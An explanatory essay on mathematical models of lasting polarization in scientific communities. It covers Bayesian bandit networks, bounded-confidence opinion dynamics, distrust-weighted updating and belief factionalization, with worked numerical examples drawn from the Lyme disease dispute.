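# Trusting those who agree: models of lasting polarization among scientists, and the dispute over AI risk

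## How scientists who share evidence normally reach agreement in the models

Scientific polarization occurs when a research community stays divided into groups with opposing beliefs about a question of fact, even though the groups keep sharing evidence. Philosophers of science study it with simple mathematical models in which each member of a community gathers data, learns of others' data and revises an opinion. In the simplest of these models everyone ends up agreeing, but some real research communities have stayed divided for decades.

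*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) recounts the history of research on and treatment of Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the disease in the mid-1970s around Lyme, Connecticut. The entomologist Willy Burgdorfer later isolated the bacterium, and antibiotics greatly helped many patients. In the early 1990s, Steere began to worry that physicians were using Lyme as a catch-all diagnosis and prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics to people who did not need them. He argued for more careful diagnosis, and angry patients sent him death threats.

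Physicians who believe in "chronic Lyme" think that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that longer courses help. They cite experiments in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intense treatment and could reinfect ticks. Most physicians, including Steere, instead attribute the symptoms to damage from the earlier infection or to other poorly understood illnesses such as fibromyalgia, and they cite randomized trials in which long-term antibiotics brought no benefit.

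Both groups seem to want to reduce patients' suffering, and both read the same articles. But each discounts the other's evidence. Establishment physicians regard the believers in chronic Lyme as quacks and give little weight to their clinical experience or published studies. The believers think that industry interests sway Steere and his collaborators. O'Connor and Weatherall based this account on the published debate and did not measure what individual physicians believe, so the case illustrates a pattern but does not establish its cause.

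The test case for the models will be the dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. The concerned camp gives such a catastrophe a high probability, and the sceptical camp gives it a very low one.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule fixes how a credence should change when evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the credence divided by one minus the credence:

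new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the credence and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) describes four medical researchers and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. The most optimistic researcher has a credence of 0.66 that the new treatment is better, or odds of about 1.94. Her experiment then gives a result that had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The likelihood ratio is two thirds, so her odds fall to 1.29 and her credence to 0.56. If a colleague reports a second result just as discouraging, her odds fall to 0.86 and her credence to 0.46, so she now thinks the old treatment is probably better.

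### The two-armed bandit

Her choice between the treatments is a "two-armed bandit" problem, after the slang name for a slot machine. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is either slightly better, with a success rate of 0.5 + ε, or slightly worse, with a rate of 0.5 − ε. B is in fact better, but nobody knows this, and trying A provides no evidence about B.

In 1998, the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal built a model of communities facing this problem, such as farmers deciding whether to give up a familiar crop for a new seed. Zollman applied the model to scientists choosing which method or theory to pursue. Each agent starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, the agents whose credence is above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and the others try A. They all then share their results with their neighbours in a network and update by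 Bayes' rule on everything they have seen, giving a neighbour's data the same weight as their own. O'Connor and Weatherall use only complete networks, in which everyone is everyone else's neighbour, so unequal access to data cannot explain a split in one of their communities.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and two agents have credences of 0.6 and 0.3. Only the first tries B, ten times, and succeeds seven times. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by the same number. Seven successes and three failures therefore multiply the odds by 1.5⁴, or about 5.06. The first agent's credence rises from 0.6 to 0.88. The second agent, who hears the results, applies the same factor and goes from 0.3 to 0.68. In the next round both will try B.

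### Why everyone ends up on the same side

In a complete network, every member multiplies their odds by the same factor in each round. The ratio between two members' odds therefore never changes (the first agent's odds stay three and a half times the second's), but their credences move closer together as the evidence accumulates. After one more result of the same strength, the two agents stand at 0.97 and 0.92. Since B really is better, successes outnumber failures in the long run, and the product of these factors grows without limit as long as somebody keeps trying B.

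Testing can stop, however, and then the community settles on the wrong answer. In Zollman's example the four researchers begin with credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, so two of them test the new treatment. Although the new treatment is better, there is a 0.16 probability that both get the discouraging result. If they do, the four credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46 after the data are shared. All four researchers now choose the old treatment, which yields no information about the new one, so no later result can correct the mistake. This can happen even when no one is very confident, since the most hopeful researcher still thinks the new treatment is almost as likely as not to be better.

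Bayes' rule limits the risk that the network wrongly gives up on B. If the member of a complete network who is most confident in B starts with a credence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, the shared evidence must favour the false answer by more than 9 to 1 before that member gives up. When B is in fact better, the chance of the evidence ever becoming that misleading is at most one in nine.

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each size and shape of network he compared. He counted a run as finished when every agent had chosen A or every agent had a credence above 0.9999 in B. He notes that a population could in principle stay undecided forever, but none did. O'Connor and Weatherall used a threshold of 0.99, and whenever their agents fully trusted one another, every run also ended in consensus, usually on the truth.

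The shape of the network affects how often a community gets it right. Had the hopeful researcher not heard about her colleague's bad result, she would have stayed at 0.56 and run another experiment. Zollman found the same effect in his simulations. Agents on a ring, who see only the results of the two people beside them, reached the truth more often than agents in a complete network, because a run of bad luck stayed local and somebody elsewhere kept testing B. They also took much longer. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed that sparse networks do not have this advantage across all parameter values (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*). In his own survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman limits the benefit of keeping several options in play to difficult problems, such as those where the two actions are nearly equally good. So the case for limiting communication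 is weaker than his first results suggested. This matters less for polarization, since the ring and the complete network both ended in consensus.

### What counts as polarization

O'Connor and Weatherall call a community polarized when its subgroups hold stable, opposing beliefs even though they keep exchanging evidence. Many psychologists and economists use "polarization" more narrowly to mean belief polarization, in which two people receive the same evidence and move in opposite directions. A community can polarize without this happening. One group might take up a new result while the other ignores it, and the division would last even though the groups had not moved in opposite directions. A single episode of belief polarization also doesn't create a lasting division, because later evidence may bring the two people's beliefs back together.

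Belief polarization cannot occur in the bandit model when the agents update by Bayes' rule, because they agree on the likelihood ratio of every result. A result that raises one agent's credence therefore raises every agent's.

"Group polarization", another term from psychology, describes like-minded people talking to each other and coming away with stronger views than any of them held before. In a 2017 paper, Bramson and colleagues distinguished several ways to define and measure lasting division, and Zollman's survey describes "polarization" as a name for a large cluster of concepts. Whether one stubborn dissenter in a community of twenty counts as polarization, for example, depends on the definition.

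### Agents who listen only to those near them

Modellers struggled to explain lasting division long before anyone applied bandit problems to science. Empirical studies suggest that people's opinions tend to grow more alike when they talk to each other. In a classic 1950 study, students living in housing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tended to adopt their neighbours' beliefs. The early models reproduced this tendency but had difficulty producing lasting disagreement. If agents repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of the opinions around them, they converge on a single value under very weak assumptions. In 1964, R. P. Abelson complained that so many models ended in agreement that one had to ask "what on earth one must assume" to get a community with two camps.

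Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), showed that one change to repeated averaging can leave agents divided. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and, in every round, averages only with agents whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of its own, called the confidence radius. In single runs with 625 random starting opinions, a radius of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, a radius of 0.15 left two camps, and a radius of 0.25 produced consensus. They then ran the simulation 50 times for each of 40 radii, with new starting opinions each time, and found the same progression from many opinions to two camps to consensus as the radius grew.

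Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, give an example in which twelve connected agents split into separate camps. The radius is 0.1. Two agents start at 0, two at 0.4 and two at 0.8, with one each at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so a chain of confidence runs from one end of the scale to the other. In the first round, the agent at 0.1 averages its opinion with the two at 0 and the one at 0.2, and moves down to 0.075. The agent at 0.2 has one neighbour on each side and stays where it is. The two are now 0.125 apart and no longer influence each other. After three rounds, five separate opinions remain, and they don't change again.

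The split is permanent because the agents on each side of a gap average only among themselves, and an average can never lie beyond the most extreme opinion in the group. In larger populations the split starts at the ends of the scale. Agents there have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch together. These bunches then draw in agents from the thinly populated stretches nearby until the population splits in the middle.

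There is no truth in this model, however. An opinion of 0.2 is as good as one of 0.8, and no experiment could favour either. That may suit disputes about values, but the Lyme physicians disagree about what a bacterium does. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, therefore added a pull towards the correct answer:

new opinion = α × truth + (1 − α) × average of the opinions within reach

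The number α is the strength of the pull, and can be thought of as the agent's own ability to gather evidence. Hegselmann and Krause proved that if every agent has some pull, however small, all of them end up at the truth. Suppose there are two camps, each internally agreed but too far apart to influence the other, and α = 0.01 for everyone. Every round removes one per cent of each camp's remaining distance from the truth, so the distance halves about every 69 rounds. Both camps therefore converge on the truth even though they ignore each other.

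Division can survive only if some agents are not drawn toward the truth and form their opinions only from those of others. Hegselmann and Krause conjectured from simulations that the truth seekers in such a population would still arrive at the truth, and Kurz and Rambau proved it. The proof took some work because agents who ignore the truth can pull a truth seeker away from the truth even after it has come arbitrarily close. The agents who ignore the truth may stay wrong permanently if they start out of reach of every truth seeker.

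O'Connor and Weatherall object that this does not describe a divided science. The physicians on both sides of the Lyme dispute treat patients and read trials, so the split can't be explained by the presence of people indifferent to evidence. They also point out that an agent in the 2006 model can never give up on a theory that may be true, because the pull toward the truth acts on it in every round, whatever it believes or does. Scientists who have lost faith in a treatment stop testing it, and so stop producing evidence about it. The bandit model includes this, but its fully trusting agents always agree in the end. O'Connor and Weatherall's own model keeps the bandit problem but makes trust depend on how close two agents' beliefs are. A sceptic who has stopped testing B can then learn about it only from the colleagues she trusts least.

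## How distrust of those who disagree splits a community for good

O'Connor and Weatherall explain their model with two imaginary scientists, Ian and Jill. Ian tells Jill the result of an experiment. In Zollman's model she would treat his result as if it were her own, but here she gives it less weight the further Ian's credence in B is from hers. This is agreement-weighted trust, which means giving more weight to evidence from sources whose beliefs are closer to one's own.

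Jill has to judge whether Ian is a reliable researcher, and her clearest guide is her own view of the question he studies. If his view is very different, she suspects that something is wrong with his work. O'Connor and Weatherall call this habit justifiable and widespread, though they don't claim it is rational. They distinguish it from confirmation bias, in which people accept evidence that suits them and resist evidence that doesn't. Jill judges evidence only by its source, so she discounts a report from Ian just as heavily when it supports her opinion as when it supports his.

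### Jeffrey's rule and the discount

Ordinary Bayesian updating is for evidence that a person has become certain of. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the probability of the evidence first goes to 1, and the person's other credences then adjust. Jill isn't certain that Ian's evidence is sound. She therefore uses a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which extends Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence:

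new credence in H = P(H if E) × P′(E) + P(H if not E) × P′(not E)

H is the claim that B is better, and E is the result Ian reports. P(H if E) is what Jill's credence in H would be if she were sure of the result, and P(H if not E) is what it would be if she were sure the result had not occurred. P′(E) is the probability she gives the result after hearing Ian. If P′(E) is 1, the second term of the sum is zero and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

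Jeffrey's rule leaves open what P′(E) should be, as *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) notes, so O'Connor and Weatherall had to supply a formula for it:

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is the probability Jill assigned to the result before Ian spoke. The belief distance, d, is the absolute difference between their credences. The mistrust multiplier, m, sets how fast trust falls as that distance grows. The term min(1, d × m) is the smaller of 1 and d times m.

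At a distance of 0, P′(E) is 1 and Jill believes Ian completely. Agents are at distance 0 from themselves, so they fully trust their own results. When d × m reaches 1, P′(E) equals P(E), so hearing from Ian doesn't change Jill's beliefs.

A little algebra makes the rule easier to use. Write w for min(1, d × m). Jill's probability that the result occurred is then (1 − w) + w × P(E), and her probability that it did not is w × P(not E). Putting both into Jeffrey's rule and collecting the terms that contain w gives:

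new credence = (1 − w) × P(H if E) + w × (P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E))

The long expression in brackets is Jill's old credence in H, divided into the case where E happens and the case where it doesn't. So:

new credence = (1 − w) × Bayesian posterior + w × old credence

The Bayesian posterior is the credence she would reach if she trusted Ian fully. The discount, w, is the share of the report's effect that she ignores. If w is 0.6, her credence moves 40% as far as it would with full trust.

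The distance at which w reaches 1 resembles the confidence radius in Hegselmann and Krause's model, but agents in that model give equal weight to everyone inside the radius, while Jill's trust falls gradually to zero as the distance grows.

### An enthusiast and two sceptics

Let m = 2, so that trust falls to zero at a distance of 0.5. B succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. An enthusiast with a credence of 0.6 tries B ten times and reports seven successes. This result multiplies the odds by about 5.06, as in the fully trusting example, and raises the enthusiast's credence to 0.88.

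A sceptic at 0.3 would move to 0.68 if she trusted him fully. But she is 0.3 away from him, so her discount is 0.6 and her new credence is 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.45. Both have moved towards B, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43. If he now reports another seven successes in ten, she discounts 86% of the effect and moves to just over 0.50.

That is barely enough to make her try B herself. From then on she has her own results, which she doesn't discount. Seven successes in ten would raise her confidence that B is better to about 0.84. If she gets four or fewer, which happens about one time in six even though B is better, she drops to about 0.3 or lower and goes back to A. By then the enthusiast is at about 0.97, too far from her view to influence her.

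A second sceptic starts at 0.2. She is 0.4 away from the enthusiast, so her discount is 0.8, and his first report moves her only to 0.27. He has meanwhile moved to 0.88, so they are now 0.61 apart and his further reports have no effect on her. She also can't learn about B herself, because she is using A. The two sceptics' starting credences differed by only 0.1, but the first has a good chance of learning the truth and the second has almost none.

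O'Connor and Weatherall work through only the first report to the sceptic at 0.3. The other figures come from applying their formula to further cases.

The second sceptic ignores the enthusiast's reports only while his confidence stays above about 0.77. If his next ten trials brought just three successes, which has a probability of about 4%, he would fall back to 0.60 and she would give some weight to his next report. She would still have ignored the report of those three successes, although it supported her own opinion, because he was at 0.88 when he made it. He is less likely to fall back below 0.77 as he grows more confident. If he has reached 0.99 and goes on testing B, his own evidence must favour the false answer by about 29 to 1 to bring him back to 0.77, and the chance of that ever happening is at most one in 29.

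A colleague with a middling opinion could also shift her opinion. If someone at 0.55 reported the same seven successes, she would go from 0.27 to 0.44. But anyone at 0.55 is testing B too, and that one result would raise this colleague to 0.86, so the people best placed to persuade a sceptic tend not to stay in the middle for long.

### How the same evidence drives people apart

Once people discount each other's reports, they all see the same results but weigh them differently, so two people's beliefs can move in opposite directions.

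O'Connor and Weatherall describe an agent with credence 0.55 who by chance gets misleading results against B, while another with credence 0.9 gets good results in its favour. Suppose these are three successes in ten and seven in ten, with the same success rates as before. Under full trust the two results cancel exactly, and neither agent's credence changes. If m = 1, each discounts the other's report by 35%, so the first falls from 0.55 to about 0.43 and the second rises from 0.90 to 0.93. (This assumes that they update on their own result first. In the opposite order, the first falls to 0.37.) This is belief polarization, which could not happen under full trust. The first agent has also stopped testing B, and each now trusts the other less than before.

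The size of each report also matters, because under this rule a sceptic can be better off hearing the evidence all at once. Suppose the enthusiast reports to the same sceptic, at 0.3 with m = 2, after every trial, and his first four trials succeed. He again ends up at 0.88, since four successes multiply the odds by the same 5.06 as seven successes and three failures. She ends up at 0.39 instead of 0.45, because his belief was further from hers with each report. After one more success he is at 0.92, and she no longer listens to him.

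Everyone in the network stays connected to everyone else, but O'Connor and Weatherall suggest treating the distances as weights on the connections, some of which strengthen over time while others weaken.

### What the simulations produced

O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They varied community size from 2 to 20 agents, B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, the number of trials per agent in each round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3. A run counted as a true consensus when every credence was above 0.99 and as a false consensus when every credence was below 0.5. It counted as polarized when some agents were above 0.99 and all the others were at 0.5 or below, too far from the believers to be influenced by them. Sceptics in a polarized community could hold quite different credences, since each sceptic's credence stopped changing once the believers'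 reports no longer influenced it.

Across all settings, 50% of runs ended in polarization, 40% in true consensus and 10% in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these shares too seriously, because they depend on the choice of settings. No run can stay polarized when m is 1 or less, but almost every run does when trust is low enough, so the overall shares depend on how many runs of each kind the modellers included. They did not choose the values of m to match any measured level of distrust among scientists. *Ignorance in Social Networks* also notes that their paper doesn't break the overall shares down by m, although it charts the share of polarized runs against m for some settings.

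A run counts as polarized even if only one person in twenty never comes to agree with the rest, so the results don't mean that half the communities split into two sizeable camps. O'Connor and Weatherall recognized this objection but preferred not to pick an arbitrary minimum size for a camp. They attribute the slightly higher rate of polarization in larger communities to the greater chance that a large group contains at least one lasting dissenter.

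The mistrust multiplier had a strong effect on how often communities polarized. Weatherall (2025), in *Polarization and Factionalization*, a lecture on this line of work, explains that m determines how low the sceptics' credences must be for a split to last. The limits follow from the formula. For sceptics facing believers at 0.99, they are:

| m | Distance at which trust runs out | Sceptics who are out of reach |
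|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (never attained) | None |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | Those at 0.08 or below |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | Those at 0.32 or below |
| 2 | 0.50 | Those at 0.49 or below |
| 3 | 0.33 | All those at 0.5 or below |

At m = 1.1, only someone who is almost sure that B is worse can hold out. At m = 2, nearly everyone who still prefers A once the believers are confident will prefer it for good. A higher m can't add many more holdouts at that stage, though it makes trust fall faster in the early rounds. O'Connor and Weatherall found that values above 3 made little difference.

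Stronger evidence reduced polarization because it raised credences more quickly. Suppose B succeeds 80% of the time if it is better and 20% if it is worse, and the enthusiast at 0.6 reports eight successes in ten. The enthusiast's odds that B is better now rise by a factor of about 4,100. With m = 2, the sceptic at 0.3 rises to 0.58 after one report and starts testing B, whereas with the weaker evidence she needed two reports to get just past 0.50.

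The sceptic at 0.2, however, reaches only 0.36. She keeps a fifth of the report's effect, so even conclusive proof would have moved her only a fifth of the way from 0.2 to 1. The enthusiast discounts nothing in his own results, so he becomes almost certain at once, and his belief is then too far from hers for her to trust his results. This fits O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, in which nearly all communities polarized when trust was low enough, even if B was obviously better.

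More distrust also left more agents with the wrong belief. When m was small, the agents testing B persuaded many of the others before losing their trust, but when m was large, most of those who began as sceptics remained sceptics. Distrust can't help in these simulations because every agent runs sound experiments and reports them honestly, so an agent who discounts another's results only loses good evidence.

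In the model's polarized runs, the enthusiasts are always right. If B were worse, the agents testing it would eventually see enough bad results of their own to give it up, and everyone would end up on A. A lasting split therefore requires that B be better and that the sceptics' own work give them no information about it. This doesn't show that the enthusiasts in a real dispute are right. Among the Lyme physicians, unlike the model's agents, both sides have evidence of their own.

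### Anti-updating

In the version described so far, the worst that can happen to a report is that Jill ignores it. O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which she may move away from what a report supports because of who reported it, which is called anti-updating. The formula is almost the same:

P′(E) = max(1 − d × m × (1 − P(E)), 0)

The formula works as before until d × m reaches 1. Beyond that, P′(E) falls below P(E), so Jill thinks the result less likely than she did before Ian reported it. She is treating him as someone who may be trying to mislead her. The maximum is there only because a probability can't be negative.

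If the sceptic who went from 0.2 to 0.27 ignores distant colleagues, she stays at 0.27 whatever the enthusiast reports. If she anti-updates instead, his second report of seven successes in ten lowers her credence to about 0.23, and a third lowers it to 0.20. By then she distrusts him so much that P′(E) has fallen to 0, meaning she is certain he did not get seven successes. The better B performs for the enthusiast, the more such reports she hears and the more confident she becomes that B is worse.

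Polarized communities therefore end up further apart. The sceptics all sink below 0.01, rather than stopping at various credences below 0.5, while the believers are above 0.99 as before. Polarization is also slightly more common than in the ignoring version. Some agents would eventually be persuaded by their own results or those of colleagues with similar beliefs, but their reaction against distant believers outweighs this good evidence. Anti-updating also usually leaves more people with false beliefs, and the difference grows with m. The few exceptions are mostly in small communities, where chance plays a larger part.

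Lasting polarization does not depend on anti-updating, though. Ignoring people is enough.

### Why trust has to run out completely

With m = 1, two agents would lose all trust in each other only if one were certain that B is better and the other were certain that it is worse. No agent in the model becomes certain, because the evidence never moves a credence to 0 or 1. Every sceptic therefore keeps responding a little to every believer, and the community always reaches a consensus eventually.

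Persuading a sceptic can take a long time. Suppose a sceptic at 0.05 hears from a believer at 0.99 that B has succeeded seven times in ten, with the same 60% and 40% success rates as before. If she trusted him fully, she would move to 0.21, but with m = 1 she discounts the report by 94% and reaches only 0.06. If the believer stays at 0.99 and keeps sending equally good results, she needs nine reports to get past 0.5, while a trusting sceptic would need two. Her belief rises slowly at first because she trusts him least when their beliefs are furthest apart.

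In O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, communities with m = 1 took two to three times as long on average to reach consensus as communities with full trust. Before agreeing, they could go through a period of "transient polarization", in which one group's credence is above 0.99 and the other's is still below 0.5. A survey during this period would show the same two camps as in a community that had split permanently.

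Other researchers have rebuilt the model and found a similar delay. This check is useful because an online catalogue of computational models lists no code for O'Connor and Weatherall's paper. *Ignorance in Social Networks* comes from PolyGraphs, a project that simulates how ignorance persists among rational inquirers, described by Ball, Koliousis and colleagues (2024) in *Computational Philosophy*. The simulations used communities of 16 and 64 agents, and the comparison covered only the runs that ended in true consensus. With 16 agents, 16 trials each per round and a success rate of 0.501 for B, communities reached the truth in an average of 5,121 rounds with full trust and 14,649 with m = 1. Across the eight combinations of settings, communities took about 2.4 to 4.2 times as long with m = 1 as with full trust.

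The PolyGraphs team also replaced d with its square, a gentler discount, and with its square root, a harsher one. Neither rule lets trust run out, but both slowed communities in reaching the truth. Squaring d made runs 1.2 to 1.9 times as long as under full trust. Taking the root mostly made them about four to nine times as long, but in one setting the average was 9,962 rounds, compared with 14 under full trust. A few extremely slow runs could produce an average like that, so it is a poor guide to the length of a typical run. When m was above 1, the team found that communities were more likely than under full trust to remain ignorant in the long run.

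O'Connor and Weatherall admit that their straight-line formula is arbitrary. They repeated the simulations with functions in which trust falls along an exponential or S-shaped curve, and got much the same results. A permanent split requires a distance that two agents can actually reach, beyond which a report no longer makes its content any more probable to the listener. Without such a distance, the sceptics always retain some trust.

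They also describe an S-shaped function in which trust approaches zero but never reaches it. Polarization is then unstable in principle, but the community may take so long to agree that the split is stable for practical purposes. If the sceptic at 0.27 never discounts a report by more than 99%, she would need about 60 reports of seven successes in ten to get past 0.5, while a single report would be enough if she trusted the source fully. If each report were a clinical trial, the dispute might well outlast the careers of the physicians who began it.

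## How distrust ties unrelated beliefs together

People who disagree about one subject often disagree about others that have no obvious connection with it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) notes that people in the United States who think humans are causing climate change also tend to favour gun regulation, though neither opinion is a reason for the other. Researchers who disagree over AI risk may also disagree about unrelated subjects.

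In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) offered an explanation for such bundles that doesn't rely on ideology or party loyalty, the causes people often cite. They extended their earlier model to agents who work on several questions at once, and found that when agents distrust those who disagree with them, their answers to different questions can become correlated. The community then divides into factions, groups whose members share a bundle of beliefs on unrelated questions and distrust those who hold other bundles.

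### Trust measured across several questions

Each question is a separate bandit problem with its own actions A and B, and a result on one question has no bearing on any other. Agents discount each other's reports much as they do in the single-question model, but the belief distance d now covers all their beliefs. For two questions it is the straight-line distance between two points on a square:

d = √((difference on question 1)² + (difference on question 2)²)

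Suppose Jill has a credence of 0.2 on question 1 and 0.4 on question 2, while Ian has 0.9 and 0.6. Let m = 1.5, so that Jill stops trusting Ian at a distance of 0.67, and let the success rates be 60% and 40%, as before. Ian tries B on question 2 ten times and reports seven successes. If only question 2 counted, Jill and Ian would be 0.2 apart. Jill would discount 30% of the report, raise her credence from 0.4 to 0.66 and begin testing B herself.

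Over both questions, however, Jill and Ian are 0.73 apart, so she ignores his report, stays at 0.4 on question 2 and keeps choosing A. Ian's result takes him to 0.88 on question 2, and the distance between them grows to 0.85. If the same seven successes had come from Kim, who shares Jill's 0.2 on question 1 and Ian's 0.6 on question 2, Jill would have moved to 0.66. Her disagreement with Ian on question 1 has stopped her from learning from his result on question 2.

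The straight-line distance is never smaller than the gap on any single question, so Ian and Jill would still be at least 0.7 apart even if they agreed exactly on ten other subjects. Real people may be more forgiving. Under a rule that averaged the gaps, agreement on other subjects would restore some trust.

### When bundles form and when they dissolve

Weatherall and O'Connor ran 1,024 simulations for each combination of settings. They measured how closely two beliefs were related with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship. They used its absolute value because a community can be just as factional when each camp is right about one question as when one camp is right about both.

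In a small group, beliefs about unrelated questions can be correlated by chance. Among ten agents whose credences on two questions are independent, the absolute value of the correlation coefficient averages about 0.27. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore compared their results with a baseline in which agents learned about each question separately.

In one set of simulations, the community was already split on one question when its members began to learn about another. Their new beliefs lined up with the old division more closely than in the baseline. A community of six shows how this can happen. Three members have a credence of 0 on question 1 and three have a credence of 1. With m at least 1, neither camp trusts the other at all. Each member starts with a random credence on question 2 and has an even chance of being willing to test B. All three members of a given camp prefer A in one case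 out of eight, and in about 22% of such communities exactly one camp is unanimous for A. That camp never learns anything about B, while the other can find out that B is better. If all six trusted one another, the chance that nobody would test B would be only one in 64.

Bundles also formed when agents learned about both questions together, with no initial division. This requires m to be above 1/√2, or about 0.71. The greatest possible distance between two agents is √2, the diagonal of the square, so when m is 1/√2 or less, d × m never exceeds 1 and no agent loses all trust in another. On a single question the limit is m = 1. A community with m between 0.71 and 1 will therefore always reach consensus if its members decide whom to trust on each question separately, but it can split permanently if they judge one another on both together.

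In this range a lasting split is possible only between opposite corners of the square. An agent who is right about question 1 alone is less than 1 away from the agents who are right about both, so she keeps a little trust in them and eventually joins them. Agents who doubt B on both questions can be too far away to trust them at all. At m = 0.8, an agent with the same credence on each question has no trust in believers at 0.99 if that credence is about 0.1 or lower. Once the agents in between have moved, an agent's view on one question predicts her view on the other.

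The camps can also form at the other two corners, with one right only about question 1 and the other right only about question 2. So which beliefs end up together depends on the starting credences and on chance results in the early experiments.

At high values of m the correlation falls again. When m = 2, agents ignore anyone at a distance of 0.5 or more, so an agent who accepts B on question 1 but has a credence of 0.49 or less on question 2 ignores colleagues who are certain of both. Four camps can then last: one right about both questions, one right about neither, and two that are each right about a different question. If the camps are equally large, the correlation is zero. Very distrustful communities are thus more divided, but a member's opinion on one question is harder to predict from their opinion on the other.

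Weatherall and O'Connor also found factions in models with more than two questions. With three questions, the greatest possible distance is √3, and the limit on m falls to about 0.58. Just above that limit, only camps that disagree on all three questions can last. Above 0.71, camps that agree on one of the three can last too.

Part of this effect comes from how the model measures distance. Two agents with random credences are on average 0.33 apart on one question, 0.52 apart on two and 0.66 apart on three, so the same m produces less trust as the number of questions grows. The result doesn't show that merely thinking about more subjects makes people more divided.

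True belief declined too. Disagreement on any question adds to the distance between two agents, so for given credences they discount each other's reports at least as heavily as they would if they considered each question alone. As in the single-question model, the extra discounting only wastes good evidence.

### Reading the first belief as a social identity

In the community that starts out split, people's beliefs about question 1 affect what they learn about question 2 only through trust. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that these beliefs could therefore stand for a social identity. The beliefs could represent membership of a political party, for example, provided that people trust fellow members more than outsiders.

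Party members who listen mostly to one another could then come to share a view about a medical treatment, even if the party has no position on it and nobody adopts the view out of loyalty. A survey in which party membership predicted factual beliefs would fit this explanation, but it would fit equally well if an earlier factual dispute had divided the community.

A disagreement about values might reduce trust on a question of fact for more than one reason. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) sets out two Bayesian models in which a listener knows whether a speaker shares her position on a moral issue. In one, a speaker who disagrees with her seems less competent, and in the other he seems to have different goals. Both models make him less persuasive on another question, but only the one based on goals allows anti-updating. The identity reading doesn't specify which of these reasons applies.

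### Davis's replication

Weatherall and O'Connor's paper did not appear to come with code, so Zack Davis wrote his own in *Python 3 source code for "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization" replication/commentary* (2020). He gave 200 agents three questions. On each question, B succeeded 51% of the time, and agents who favoured B tried it 50 times per round for 20 rounds, with m = 2. Some agents reached the truth on all three questions, and the others formed groups that were wrong about at least one.

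Davis's trust rule is the same as the version without anti-updating. He left out the listener's prior probability of the evidence and thought this simplified the rule, but that probability cancels out anyway, as it does in the single-question model.

The replication supports the claim that camps form, but it provides less evidence about correlation between beliefs. Davis did not calculate a correlation coefficient, and his graph shows eight colours because he told the clustering program to look for eight groups. At m = 2, camps that differ on a single question can ignore each other, so all eight combinations of opinion can last and correlations between beliefs should be weak.

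Davis also objected to the lesson Weatherall and O'Connor drew, that discounting evidence from colleagues who disagree is reasonable for an individual but goes wrong when a whole community does it. He replied that each individual is already making a mistake, because the agents treat those colleagues as sources of misleading evidence when they aren't. In his view, the problem is that the agents' trust doesn't match their colleagues' trustworthiness.

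Some readers of the replication answered that trustworthiness may be hard to judge. If people slant their reports towards what they already believe, and most of them start out wrong, a fully trusting community might all end up wrong, while factions would leave at least somebody with the right answer. Other readers suggested ways to reunite the community, such as never discounting a report completely, or having everyone occasionally try the action they think is worse.

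One reader changed the code so that agents estimated B's success rate instead of choosing between two possible values. The agents' final estimates were either correct or too low. Agents who overrated B kept testing it and found their mistake, while those who underrated it stopped testing it.

### Source filtering

Jansson, a researcher on cultural evolution, and the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi reached a similar result with a different model. Their paper *The emergence of polarised groups through source filtering* (2025) compares two ways agents might decide what to accept when they exchange ideas. Under content filtering, an agent rejects information that conflicts with its current beliefs. Under source filtering, it accepts or rejects information according to how credible it finds the source. The more consistent the source's beliefs as a whole are with the agent's own, the more credible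 the agent finds it.

With source filtering, the population quickly formed two large groups that opposed each other on every subject, even though the subjects started out independent. Content filtering could also produce opposing groups, but the beliefs within each group followed logical or factual connections that already existed. In *Polarization*, a Stockholm University report on the study, Jansson concludes that issues with no logical connection can become linked simply because people mostly trust information from those who already think more or less as they do.

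The model represents evidence as a change in how readily agents pick up or lose a particular belief. Jansson and Hattiangadi found that when one belief had this kind of advantage, the advantage spread to other beliefs in the same bundle. If good evidence attracts people to one claim, they become more inclined to trust those who already hold it, and so to accept their other beliefs. An unsupported claim could therefore gain followers because it is bundled with a well-supported one. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, by contrast, an unrelated disagreement can keep agents from accepting a truth.

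Source filtering resembles the collaborative filtering that many digital platforms use, which recommends an item to someone because people with similar tastes liked it. The mechanism may therefore explain how such platforms contribute to polarization, though the resemblance isn't evidence of how much they contribute.

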